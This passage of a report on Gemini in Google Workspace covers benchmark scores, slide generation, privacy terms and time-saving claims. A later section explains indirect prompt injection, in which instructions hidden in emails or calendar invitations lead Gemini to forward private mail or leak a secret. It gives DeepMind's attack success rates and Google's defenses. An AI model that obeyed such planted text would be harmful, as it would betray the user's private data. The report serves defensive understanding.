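The overall rise is far too large to be chance, but it may not all reflect better products. The questions and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Ma and colleagues reworded the questions and moved the data around to stop models from recalling the original forum threads, but that doesn't help if a model has trained on the benchmark itself.

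Google does not appear to have published a newer SpreadsheetBench score for Gemini in Sheets, so the score of 70.48% applies to the March 2026 beta. Google may have changed the underlying model since then.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Some of the questions that Gemini failed may have been impossible to answer reliably. In 2025, Shortcut reviewed the whole test with its original authors. It first ran its own agent several times on each question. If the agent kept giving the same answer and kept failing, Shortcut suspected that the question was flawed. Spreadsheet specialists then reviewed every question, and the original authors checked the final set.

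The reviewers found that some questions had more than one reasonable answer or didn't specify a date format. Others used functions such as `TODAY()`, whose result changes daily and so can't match a fixed answer file. Some asked for colors or borders, which the marking program can't check.

They removed 216 of the 912 questions and changed another 382, about two thirds of the test in total. Most of the changes were to the wording, but 93 questions also got a new answer file. The removed questions and those with new answer files total at least 309, more than the roughly 269 that Gemini failed. The two groups certainly don't match exactly, since an AI can choose the expected reading of an ambiguous question by chance. Still, a perfect spreadsheet assistant would probably have scored well below 100% on the original test. The same problems may have lowered the human experts' scores.

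### The verified subset

After these repairs, 696 questions remained. The original authors dropped 296 of them as too easy, leaving the 400 questions of SpreadsheetBench Verified. "Verified" in that name describes the questions, whereas on the leaderboard it describes how someone obtained a score.

Scores on this subset are much higher. Shortcut averaged 86% over four runs when it released the set in December 2025. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* later reported that score for the company's Excel assistant and listed the leader, DealGlass's Tetra-Beta-2, at 94.25%. Sigurðarson's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (2026) reported a score of 91.25% in July for an agent from the software company GRID.

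These scores can't be compared with Gemini's 70.48%. Removing faulty questions should raise a system's score, while removing easy ones should lower it, and nobody has published a result for Gemini in Sheets on the 400-question subset. Shortcut, which helped revise the test and also competes in it, acknowledges that the subset may be easier overall. The original authors had the final say over the questions.

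Even the revised set contains errors. GPT for Work examined its 30 failures and judged only 11 to be real mistakes and the other 19 debatable. For example, one user asked to delete "blank rows" above a certain cell but didn't say whether a row counts as blank if only its first column is empty. The assistant deleted only completely empty rows, and the marking program failed it.

The company proposed 21 corrections, including six for wrongly named files and six for errors in the evaluation. The maintainers accepted four. An entrant has an interest in finding fault with the questions it failed, so the four accepted corrections are stronger evidence than the 19 debatable answers.

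Sigurðarson's results are more useful for judging small gaps between products. GRID ran the same agent five times on 100 of the questions, using settings meant to remove randomness from the model's choices. The agent passed 12 of the questions in some runs and failed them in others. Sigurðarson concludes that a single score has several points of noise and that gaps of a point or two are "mostly comparisons of luck".

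That applies to Gemini's 1.6-point lead in March, although an average of several runs would vary less than a single score. GRID also published the transcripts and output files from its leaderboard run, so outsiders can check which questions its agent failed and why. Google published nothing similar in its two posts.

Because Gemini's results vary, a prompt that fails in Sheets may work the second time. Gemini can also fail a task that it completed last week, so its work still needs checking after one good result.

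### SpreadsheetBench 2

Scores above 90% on the verified subset leave little room to tell good systems apart. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) introduces a harder test, based mainly on business workbooks instead of forum questions. Its 321 tasks average 11.8 worksheets per file and 594 cells to change. Financial experts spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the test.

The benchmark's tasks generally use a finished workbook with a section deleted or errors inserted. The AI has to restore the missing section or find the errors without being told where they are. Other tasks require charts, which a second AI model marks against a checklist.

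Except for charts, the marking is stricter than in the first test because every cell in the workbook has to match the answer file, including those the AI was not supposed to change. An AI that completes a forecast correctly but damages a formula on another sheet therefore fails the task.

The researchers tested eight models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 34.89%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 26.79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.68%. The results varied widely by type of task:

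| Type of task | Tasks | Average worksheets | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modeling | 100 | 15.3 | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 100 | 21.1 | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Completing templates | 97 | 1.2 | 52.6% | 28.9% |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 62.5% | 41.7% |

The models got a much higher percentage of cells right than of whole tasks. In financial modeling, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly filled in an average of 85% of the required cells but completed only 31% of the workbooks without an error. A person reviewing a workbook with errors would see mostly correct numbers, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

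For example, Claude was asked to fill in missing cells in a bank's financial model. It used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them at the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells it had to fill were correct. The researchers found that the models most often failed because they had not inspected the workbook closely enough or had changed the wrong cells.

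The 23.68% is the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro using the researchers' own tools for reading and changing files. It is not a score for Gemini in Sheets, which has different tools and may use a different model. The researchers also tested four finished products, not including Gemini in Sheets, on 30 of the harder tasks. The best of these, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

These results are also getting old. When Sigurðarson wrote in July, the new test's leaderboard still listed only the researchers' own runs from March. By then, GRID had tested Claude Opus 4.8, two versions newer than the leader, on the older questions.

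A company can use the researchers' method to test Gemini on its own workbooks. It can copy a finished workbook, delete one section from the copy and ask Gemini to restore it. Comparing the result with the original cell by cell will show what Gemini got wrong and whether it changed anything it should have left alone. Gemini should not have access to the original during the test, because it could find the answers there.

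## Making slides and presentations in Slides

In March 2026, Google announced a test score for Gemini in Sheets but not in Slides. The first Slides features were also more limited, because Gemini could make only one slide at a time.

### One slide at a time

To make a slide, the user opens a presentation, clicks "Ask Gemini" and describes what the slide should contain. Gemini designs it to match the rest of the deck or another presentation that the user picks. The user can also name a file to supply the content, as in Google's example "Create a summary slide based on @ProjectNotes."

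Gemini shows a preview of the new slide and doesn't change the deck until the user accepts it. The main button, "Replace", swaps the selected slide for the new one. A menu next to that button has "Insert", which adds the new slide and keeps the old one. Inserting is safer for a revision because the user can compare the two versions and delete the worse one.

Users also revise slides with prompts, such as "Convert to two columns" or "Simplify this slide with less text and add an image." Because the second prompt doesn't specify which facts to cut, Gemini might shorten "Sales rose 12%, mostly from a single order" to "Sales rose 12%", which omits the main reason for the increase.

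Gemini can also turn a table or a rough sketch into an editable chart or diagram, according to Kim. A chart made from a table is easy to check against the numbers, but a diagram made from a sketch is harder to check because Gemini has to interpret handwriting and arrows. If a whiteboard drawing has an arrow from "Testing" back to "Design" and Gemini leaves it out, the diagram will look tidy but won't show that failed designs get fixed. The user can draw the missing arrow without regenerating the diagram.

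Google announced on April 1 that the feature would support English and several other languages, but its undated help page still lists the feature as English-only.

### Editable slides and slide images

A missing arrow is easy to add to an editable slide because the slide consists of separate objects, such as text boxes, shapes and tables. Slides can also generate a slide as a single image, which may look just as good, but the user can't click on a word and change it.

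The menus make it easy to confuse the tools that produce editable slides with those that produce images. "Create" and "Enhance this slide" produce editable slides. The "Slide" option under "Help me visualize", in the Insert menu, produces an image, and Google's help page for it directs people who want an editable slide to a tool that makes one. "Beautify this slide" also produces an image, based on an existing slide.

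Suppose a slide shows sales of $4.2 million and the correct figure is $2.4 million. On an editable slide, the user can type the correct number. If the slide is an image, the user has to ask Gemini for a new version and check the whole picture again in case something else changed.

*SLIDEFORGE* (2026), which describes an experimental AI system for editing slides, explains the technical reason. The system can change a text box or table directly and leave everything around it in place, but it has to reconstruct any part of a slide that is an image. If the whole slide is an image, the system has to reconstruct all of it.

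Colleagues also can't copy a table out of an image, and a new theme won't change its fonts. *SlidesGen-Bench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures editability separately, alongside content and appearance.

The images can be very good. In *BizGenEval* (2026), a test of 26 image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 82.2 out of 100 on the harder slide tasks and 94.8 on the easier ones, but 73.0 on hard chart tasks. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the scoring. An image is a reasonable choice for an opening slide with a title and a picture, but a poor one for figures that will need updating.

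### One deck from prompt to slides

In March, Kim gave the example of a user who asks Gemini to turn a campaign plan into a pitch presentation in the company's style. On June 29, Google began releasing a tool that can do this. *Create on-brand presentations in minutes with Gemini in Google Slides* (Hu, 2026) and Google's help page describe the steps.

The final plan might have a budget of $40,000, including $12,000 for video ads. An old draft with a budget of $50,000 might still be in Drive.

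1. **Prompt.** The marketing manager chooses "Presentation" on the Slides start screen and asks for an eight-slide pitch to the company's leaders.
2. **Files.** The manager adds the final plan as a source and last year's pitch under "Match presentation style". Gemini suggests more files, and the manager adds the old draft by mistake.
3. **Questions.** Gemini asks about the length, tone and focus. The manager can answer or skip these questions.
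4. **Outline.** Gemini shows an overview, a list of sources and a brief description of each slide. The manager can edit the descriptions, add or delete slides, and click "Update plan" to get a new outline.
5. **Slides.** The manager clicks "Approve" and waits a few minutes, keeping Slides and the side panel open.
6. **Revisions.** The manager edits the finished slides by hand or with prompts.

Factual errors are easiest to catch and fix in the outline. If the outline gives the budget as $50,000 instead of $40,000, the manager can correct one line. In the finished deck, the same mistake could appear on the budget slide and again in the closing request for money. A chart could also show $12,000 for video ads as 24% of the budget instead of 30%, and searching the deck for "$50,000" would not find that error.

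But the outline may not contain the figure. If a slide is described only as "Budget by channel", the manager has no figure to correct. The list of sources is more useful here because it should include the old draft. Google's instructions don't explain how to remove a source at this stage, so the manager may have to start again, but that is still quicker than repairing eight slides. The manager can also type "Total budget: $40,000" into the slide's description.

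Android Authority's *Gemini's latest update makes presentations a cakewalk* (2026) pointed out that the outline also lets a user shorten the deck or change its focus before Gemini makes any slides. Even after approving the outline, the user still needs to check the finished slides, because Gemini can introduce new errors when it expands the brief descriptions into full slides.

Gemini has been able to edit a whole deck at once since late October, so the manager can also ask it to correct the budget on every slide, but would still need to check the percentages.

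Users who start a deck from another app may not get the same chance to check it. Daley says Gemini can build a deck from a conversation in Chat or a proposal in Docs, but doesn't mention an outline to approve in either case. In September, Gemini asked clarifying questions in Chat, and Google said they would come "soon" everywhere else. Starting in Slides is safer for a deck with important figures.

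### The earlier generator in the Gemini app

Google already had a presentation generator in October 2025, but it was in Canvas, a workspace in the separate Gemini app. The table compares the two tools as Google described them at launch:

| | Canvas, October 2025 | Slides, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | A prompt or an uploaded file | A prompt, files from Drive, and suggested emails and chats |
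| Style | Gemini provides a theme | Gemini can copy an existing deck |
| Check before the slides appear | None mentioned | An outline to edit and approve |
| Editing in Slides | After exporting the deck | Right away |
| Cheapest business plan | Business Starter | Business Standard |

Canvas is therefore more useful for a company on Business Starter, which doesn't get the newer tool. Google also offered Canvas to nonprofits and to schools on the basic Education plan. A teacher who needs a first draft on a familiar topic may not need the outline or the company style. In the campaign example, the manager would see the wrong budget only after Canvas had made the slides.

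### Tests of the finished decks

No independent test of the full decks that Gemini makes in Slides appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest is *UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten systems, including Canvas with Gemini 3 Flash. It gave them up to 126 tasks, with inputs ranging from a vague prompt to documents that averaged 128 pages.

Canvas did well on general quality, a score that combines factors such as appearance, accuracy and how well the deck follows the request. It got 8.81 out of 10 on the long-document tasks, second only to Manus, an AI agent from another company. It did much worse on some of the measures that compare a deck closely with its sources:

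| What the researchers measured | Canvas | Best AI system | Human-made decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the key points of a long document | 8.55 | 9.55 | 9.39 |
| Makes only claims that the document supports | 5.39 | 8.28 | 10.00 |
| Combines several sources into one account | 3.70 | 8.04 | 7.51 |
| Uses the important charts and pictures from a document | 1.50 | 9.50 | 8.08 |

(The human-made decks cover only some of the tasks, so they are a rough guide.)

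The second row is the most worrying. The score is the share of supported claims multiplied by ten, so on average the source supported only about 54% of the claims in a Canvas deck. Some of the other 46% may be correct facts that Gemini added from its training, but a presenter who is asked about one of them won't find the answer in the source. In the last row, the score means Canvas left out about 85% of the visuals that the researchers considered important.

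Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that made the Canvas decks, did the scoring. The researchers repeated the scoring with an OpenAI model and got nearly the same ranking of systems. They also asked three people with experience in presentation design to rank decks. Canvas came sixth of eight systems for vague prompts, sixth of nine for long documents, eighth of nine for illustrated documents, and last of seven for multiple sources. Those rankings used only five tasks of each kind, so a difference of one or two places means little.

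These results don't apply directly to Slides. Zhao and colleagues published them in May, before Google released the newer tool, which may use a different model and lets the user correct an outline. The results do suggest checking first for claims that aren't in the source and charts that are missing from the deck.

NotebookLM, a Google research tool that makes decks from a user's sources, did better overall. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 238 tasks, with an average of 54 yes-or-no checks per task. NotebookLM came first with 62.5 out of 100, but only about 45% of its slides passed the check for unsupported or contradictory details. Most of the systems were weak on layout, where NotebookLM scored 62.8 and no other system scored above 54.

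Chen and colleagues also compared their scores with people's rankings of the same decks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the agreement was 0.53, and it rose to 0.67 when they left out the check for unsupported details. This is probably because people took only about three minutes to rank five decks, long enough to notice a crowded layout but not to look up a number. A manager who skims a finished deck before a meeting may miss unsupported details for the same reason.

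Reference files can cause errors too. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tests how well AI models read office files, including PowerPoint decks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on color coding in tables but 36% on charts and 0% on speaker notes. Gemini in Slides may use another model or read files differently. Still, if last year's pitch has its sales figures only in a chart or in the notes, it makes sense to type those figures into the prompt.

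*PPTBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 33% on creating slides, and describes failures such as a model placing an image on top of the bullet points. Google has released several generations of models since then, so this result is less useful than newer ones.

None of these tests measured how closely Gemini follows a style deck, although Google promotes this as a main advantage of the new tool. In *AI-Generated Slides*, Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas (2026) used five other AI tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude, to turn chapters of a programming textbook into lecture slides. They first put style rules in the prompt but found that this made the content worse, so they dealt with the style afterward. Gemini may have the same problem, which a user can check by making the deck once with the style reference and once without it, then comparing the text.

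## Privacy, permissions and hidden instructions

Gemini has to read private files, and sometimes private email, to turn a campaign plan into a pitch or meeting minutes into a newsletter. Businesses and individuals agree to different terms, so what Google may do with that material depends on the type of account.

### Terms for business accounts

Google's privacy guide for organizations covers business, education and public sector customers on qualifying Workspace plans. Together with Google's page on Workspace Intelligence, it sets these terms:

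- **Training:** Google does not train its generative AI models on a customer's prompts, files or responses without permission. This promise is also part of the contract.
- **Advertising:** Google says it never uses the data for advertising.
- **Human review:** People do not review the content for AI training outside the organization without permission.
- **Storage:** Administrators decide how long Google keeps prompts and responses, from 90 days to indefinitely. Users can delete their own conversations unless an administrator has blocked this.
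- **Region:** The guide does not name a storage region for Gemini in Workspace. It does warn that an organization's region settings don't apply to Gemini Notebook, which makes its own copy of each Drive file a user adds.

A company that must keep its data in the European Union should get a written answer from Google about where the Gemini features handle data before turning them on.

Gemini's text follows a document's retention rules once a user inserts it there, while the conversation that produced it follows the administrator's retention setting. A summary of a confidential document may therefore remain in a saved conversation after the user deletes the document.

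When an employee rates a response, the feedback form can include the prompt, the response, and the documents or emails used to generate it, unless the employee unticks the boxes. Someone who reports a bad summary of a contract could unintentionally send Google the contract too. Google keeps feedback for up to 18 months and uses it to fix problems, but not to train the models behind these features.

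The guide is also unclear about who can see a prompt. It says collaborators can't see a user's prompts or Gemini's responses, even in a shared file. But it also describes a banner on files that outsiders can open, warning that they may be able to see prompts and AI-generated content in the document. Until Google clears this up, it is safer to keep confidential details out of prompts in those files.

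### Terms for personal AI Pro and Ultra accounts

The terms for individuals are shorter. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Gemini in these apps does not use a subscriber's content to train AI models, and it does not store prompts or responses without permission. Google also says it does not use Workspace content for advertising. The page doesn't give a storage region or retention period, or mention human review.

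Joining Workspace Experiments, the tester program through which some people got the presentation generator early, is one of two choices that can change these terms. The program's terms apply to a member's use of Gemini in all of these apps, not only to the feature being tested. They allow human reviewers to see data from the program, and Google asks members to leave confidential and identifying information out of their prompts. Google stores the data separately from the member's account for 18 months and may keep copies that reviewers have seen for up to four years.

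Turning on Personal Intelligence connects a personal account's Gmail, Drive or Photos to the Gemini app or Google Search. The shared data then falls under the terms of the Gemini app or Search, and Google may use it to train and improve models.

Since October 16, 2026, this choice can also affect advertising. Google's privacy policy had long ruled out personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) explains that the new version makes an exception for people who share that content with Google services that support personalized ads. People who haven't connected their apps are unaffected, although the headline of TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole for using your Gmail* (2026) makes the change sound broader. Asking Gemini in Docs to draft a letter doesn't connect them. People who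 have connected their apps can disconnect them, but data saved earlier may remain in their Search history, as Sood notes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (2026).

Personal Intelligence is not available for business or school accounts.

### The smart features setting

A user who doesn't want Gemini in Workspace at all can turn it off through "smart features". Google divides this setting into three switches that work independently:

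| Switch | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet | Suggested text, email sorting and summary cards within those apps |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini in Workspace, personalized search in Drive, and flights from Gmail in Calendar |
| Smart features in other Google products | Reservations in Maps, tickets in Wallet, and Personal Intelligence |

Someone who wants Gemini in Docs but not Personal Intelligence can leave the Workspace switch on and turn off the switch for other Google products. All three switches are in Gmail's settings, under "General".

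The switches are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They are on by default for organizations everywhere else, according to Google's instructions for administrators. An administrator can change the default, but each employee can override it.

While a switch is on, Google may also use the user's data to improve the features that switch controls. In Europe, Google relies on the user's consent to provide the features but on its own "legitimate interests" to improve them. Turning the switch off stops further use of the data, although Google may keep what it has already learned from it.

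### The lawsuit over the default

Thomas Thele filed a proposed class action over the default in federal court in San Jose, California, on November 11, 2025. He accused Google of "secretly" turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet that October, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to National Law Review, he also argued that the setting was misleading because it said "When you turn this setting on, you agree" even though it was already on.

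Many people also believed that Google was training its AI on their email. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reported Google's denial. The security company Malwarebytes, which had also believed the claim, blamed the misunderstanding on how Google had reworded and presented its settings. Even if the denial is correct, it doesn't settle the lawsuit, which is about whether Gemini could read messages without consent.

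Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7, 2026. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, by then two Google users, had not alleged that Gemini had affected their own data. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, says the court also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by turning the feature off.

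The ruling decided only that these plaintiffs had not shown the harm needed to sue, leaving open whether the default was lawful. The judge allowed them to try again, and MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported an amended complaint on August 18. No ruling on it appears to have been published by early December.

Plaintiffs filed a separate class action in Texas on December 1, asking a court to make Google disable the AI features in its school products (Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*, 2026).

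### What the permission rule protects

Inside an organization, the main safeguard is that Gemini answers a user only from content the user already has permission to open. This works well when sharing settings are correct, but it does not protect content that has been shared too widely by mistake.

Suppose an HR manager at a company of 60 people accidentally saves a spreadsheet called "Comp review 2026" in the "Onboarding" folder. Everyone at the company can open that folder, so they can now see the salaries. Nobody notices for months, because new employees read only the welcome guide.

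Then a designer asks Gemini, "What do senior designers earn here?" Semantic search can find the spreadsheet even though its title contains neither "salary" nor "designer". Because the designer's account has permission to open the file, Gemini can give the figures with a citation. The rule has worked as Google describes it, because access depends on whether the designer can open the file, not on whether HR meant to share it.

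The designer could have found the spreadsheet by browsing, but would have needed a reason to look in that folder. With Gemini, the designer doesn't need to know that the file exists. Gemini could also reveal the salaries by accident. For example, if a team leader asks for a job advertisement with a realistic pay range, Gemini might base the range on two colleagues' pay.

### Keeping Gemini away from a file

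The best remedy is to correct the file's sharing settings, which also stops the wrong people from opening it directly. But someone has to find the mistake first. A company can look for wrongly shared files by signing in with an ordinary employee's account and asking Gemini about pay, dismissals and medical leave.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules can catch some of the files that people miss. They scan content for sensitive information, and on supported plans they can protect the salary spreadsheet in three steps:

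1. A rule detects the pay data and labels the file as confidential.
2. The label triggers a restriction that stops people outside HR from downloading, copying or printing the file.
3. Gemini no longer retrieves the file for anyone under that restriction.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules also check text that Gemini inserts into an email or document, so they may stop an employee from sending salary figures outside the company. But a rule can miss a spreadsheet that contains only initials and numbers.

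Client-side encryption is stronger because it encrypts a file before the file reaches Google, using keys Google does not hold, so neither Gemini nor Google's employees can read the contents. This also prevents HR from using Gemini to analyze the salaries.

| Remedy | Can Gemini use the file to answer the designer? | Can the designer still open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the folder's sharing | No | No |
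| DLP rule with a download, copy and print restriction | No, if the rule detects the file | Yes |
| Client-side encryption | No | Only with access to the file and its key |
| Turn off Gemini in Drive | Yes, from another app | Yes |

The last row describes a common mistake. Google warns that turning Gemini off in one app doesn't hide that app's data from Gemini in the others, so the designer could still use Gemini in Gmail to ask about the file. The administrator's source switches wouldn't fully protect the file either, because they limit only searching.

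### Instructions hidden in emails and files

Permissions control which files Gemini can read, but they don't make the contents trustworthy. An attacker can hide instructions for an AI assistant in an email, document or calendar invitation, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the malicious request into the assistant.

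Hidden instructions work because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together and does not reliably distinguish instructions from information. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails and one of them contains a command to forward the others to a stranger, the model may treat that command as part of its task.

An assistant that reads incoming email is especially exposed to hidden instructions because anyone who knows the user's address can send them a message, without needing their password or access to their files. Gemini may have access to years of the user's private email, and it can send messages once the user confirms them.

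*Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the AI security company Adversa AI, lists confirmed cases of such weaknesses involving shared Google Docs and calendar invitation titles. It also lists a flaw that let a browser extension take over the Gemini Live panel.

### How well Google DeepMind's defenses worked

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) published the most detailed measurements of Gemini's resistance to these attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They created artificial conversations that each contained a secret, such as a passport number. In each test, the user asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event that contained a hidden instruction to pass on the secret. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini used a tool to pass it on.

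Gemini 2.0 had little built-in resistance to hidden instructions. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of conversations, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks, paired with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instruction. They attacked the new model with the same three methods, which could adapt to it:

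| Location of the hidden instruction | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, so they worked a little less than half as often. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may help explain why one method still succeeded almost every time with calendar events.

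When the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Real attackers can adapt to a new model, so a company that tests only with old attacks will overestimate its protection.

The researchers also tried eight defenses outside the model. The most successful was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information. They tested it against the method that had done best with calendar events:

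| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

In this case, the warning gave far more protection than the training. But it is hard to use in a real product because people sometimes want Gemini to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect the warning would work less well against attacks with several steps, which they did not test.

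Even a 6.2% success rate, or about 62 successes in 1,000 conversations like those in the test, is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. The rate in Workspace should be lower because the researchers tested without the product's other safeguards. Google has since released newer models, but they are not necessarily safer. The researchers found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

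### The remaining risk in 2026

Google does not claim to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote for Google's AI security team that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Google looks for new attacks through its own testers, automated tools, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variations of each attack and uses them to improve its defenses, which include:

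- fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action or removing suspicious links
- separate AI systems that look for malicious content
- further training of Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

Google tests each improvement by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without it. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much risk remains.

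Fixed rules matter because they don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Lidzborski (2026), an engineer who works on Gemini's security in Workspace, makes a similar case in the conference talk *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*. According to a summary of the talk, defenders can't win by filtering out bad prompts, so the software around the model has to limit what the model can do.

According to Google, if every email or document in a request looks suspicious, Gemini reports that it has blocked a security risk. If only some look suspicious, it leaves those out and displays the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". The answer may then be incomplete, so a user who sees that notice while comparing five suppliers' quotes should check that the answer includes all five.

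Confirmation protects users only if they read what they are confirming. Before approving an email Gemini has drafted, they should check the recipient and any attached or quoted material. An attack that changes only Gemini's answer may not trigger a confirmation. If a summary of an invoice gives new bank details, for example, the user should call the supplier on a number they already have before paying.

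## Whether the features save time

Google's two main speed claims are about Fill with Gemini, which completes cells in Sheets. Neither mentions the time a user spends checking the result.

### Google's measurements

In March 2026, Kim wrote that Fill with Gemini was nine times faster than manual entry for 100-cell tasks. The only published details of the test are in a footnote, which lists 95 participants. Google repeated the claim and the footnote in April. The Next Web described the study as internal, meaning Google tested its own product.

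Google leaves out several details that could affect the result. It doesn't specify what the participants had to enter. Looking up 100 facts on the web takes much longer by hand than labeling 100 short messages, so a lookup task would favor Gemini more. Google also doesn't say whether the same people tried both methods, how much their times varied or how many cells were correct. It may have stopped timing as soon as Gemini filled the last cell, before anyone had read the answers.

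In October, Google claimed that Gemini could be up to 55 times faster on certain 500-cell tasks. The reports by Sood and HelenTech don't include the number of participants or the method. "Up to" also suggests a best case, whereas Google stated the earlier figure without those words.

The higher figure may partly reflect a larger task rather than a sixfold increase in Gemini's speed. Typing 500 cells takes about five times as long as typing 100, but Gemini may need little extra time. If it needed none, a ninefold gain on 100 cells would become a 45-fold gain on 500, and Gemini would have to work only about 20% faster to reach a 55-fold gain.

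### How checking changes the gain

The following example is invented, with numbers that match the ninefold claim. A person needs 45 minutes to type 100 cells, or 27 seconds per cell, and Gemini needs 5 minutes. The person then spends 15 seconds checking each of Gemini's answers, which adds 25 minutes:

gain without checking = 45 ÷ 5 = 9 times

gain with checking = 45 ÷ (5 + 25) = 1.5 times

A faster Gemini would barely help, because the person would still spend 25 minutes checking the cells. Even if Gemini filled them instantly, the whole task would be only 1.8 times faster than typing. At the same pace, typing 500 cells would take 225 minutes. Gemini would fill them 55 times faster, in about 4 minutes, but checking would take another 125, so the whole task would be about 1.7 times faster.

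Faster checking makes more difference. If the web sources that Gemini now shows in each cell cut checking time to 5 seconds per cell, the work on 100 cells would be 3.4 times as fast. Checking a random sample of 20 cells for 15 seconds each would take only 5 minutes and make the work 4.5 times as fast, but it could miss errors in the other 80.

The example also slightly understates the time Gemini saves, because people make typing errors too. If the person checked the typed cells just as carefully, manual entry would take 70 minutes in total and Gemini would be 2.3 times faster.

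Skipping the check is risky even when Gemini is usually right. Suppose each cell has a 98% chance of being correct, and an error in one cell doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that all 100 cells are correct is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.133, or about 13%

On average, two cells would be wrong, and the person wouldn't know which ones. For a 95% chance of a table with no errors, each cell would need about a 99.95% chance of being correct.

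Real errors probably come in groups. If Gemini misinterprets a column name, it may get 30 cells wrong in one table and none in the next. At the same overall error rate, this would produce more error-free tables than the formula predicts, but the faulty ones would contain more errors on average.

### Pilots and surveys of Gemini in Workspace

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of Gemini in Workspace. The available evidence comes from pilots and surveys, mostly by Google or organizations that were introducing Gemini.

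Arizona's Department of Administration ran a four-week pilot in September 2024 with more than 200 users at nine agencies. The results suggested that employees could gain 2.5 hours a week, according to StateScoop's *Pilot Program on GenAI Use with Gemini for Workspace*. In Malaysia, 270 public officers joined a pilot that began in December 2024. Google Cloud reported that 97% of them saved time and that the saving was 3.25 hours per person per week, according to CRN Asia's *Google Cloud empowers nearly half a million civil servants in Malaysia*.

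The Malaysian figures came from user feedback and usage data. Usage data can show how often someone opened Gemini, but researchers need a comparison group or the user's own estimate to tell how long the same work would have taken without it.

The choice of participants can also affect a pilot's results. InnovateUS's *Utah's Journey Implementing Gemini Across State Government* describes how Utah distributed 257 Gemini licenses from June 2024, partly based on employees' interest. People who are keen to try the software may benefit from it more than their colleagues would.

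Google surveyed more than 1,200 leaders and employees in six countries, who reported weekly time savings, according to Digital Watch's *Workplace study highlights Gemini's impact on creativity*. Google also commissioned a 2026 study from Forrester Consulting, which put the economic benefit of Gemini's assistance at $76.1 million for a "composite organization", a model company that Forrester based on interviews with customers. That figure doesn't show how long any particular task took.

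The three government pilots can't show whether the March 2026 features save time, because they began in 2024, long before Gemini could build a complete spreadsheet or presentation inside the apps.

### The randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best evidence on a comparable assistant comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the workers received access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months.

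The researchers measured time from activity logs in Microsoft's apps, so the results don't depend on workers' own estimates. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment makes the study much stronger evidence than a customer survey.

| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change from receiving a license | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
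| Time on email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.63 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

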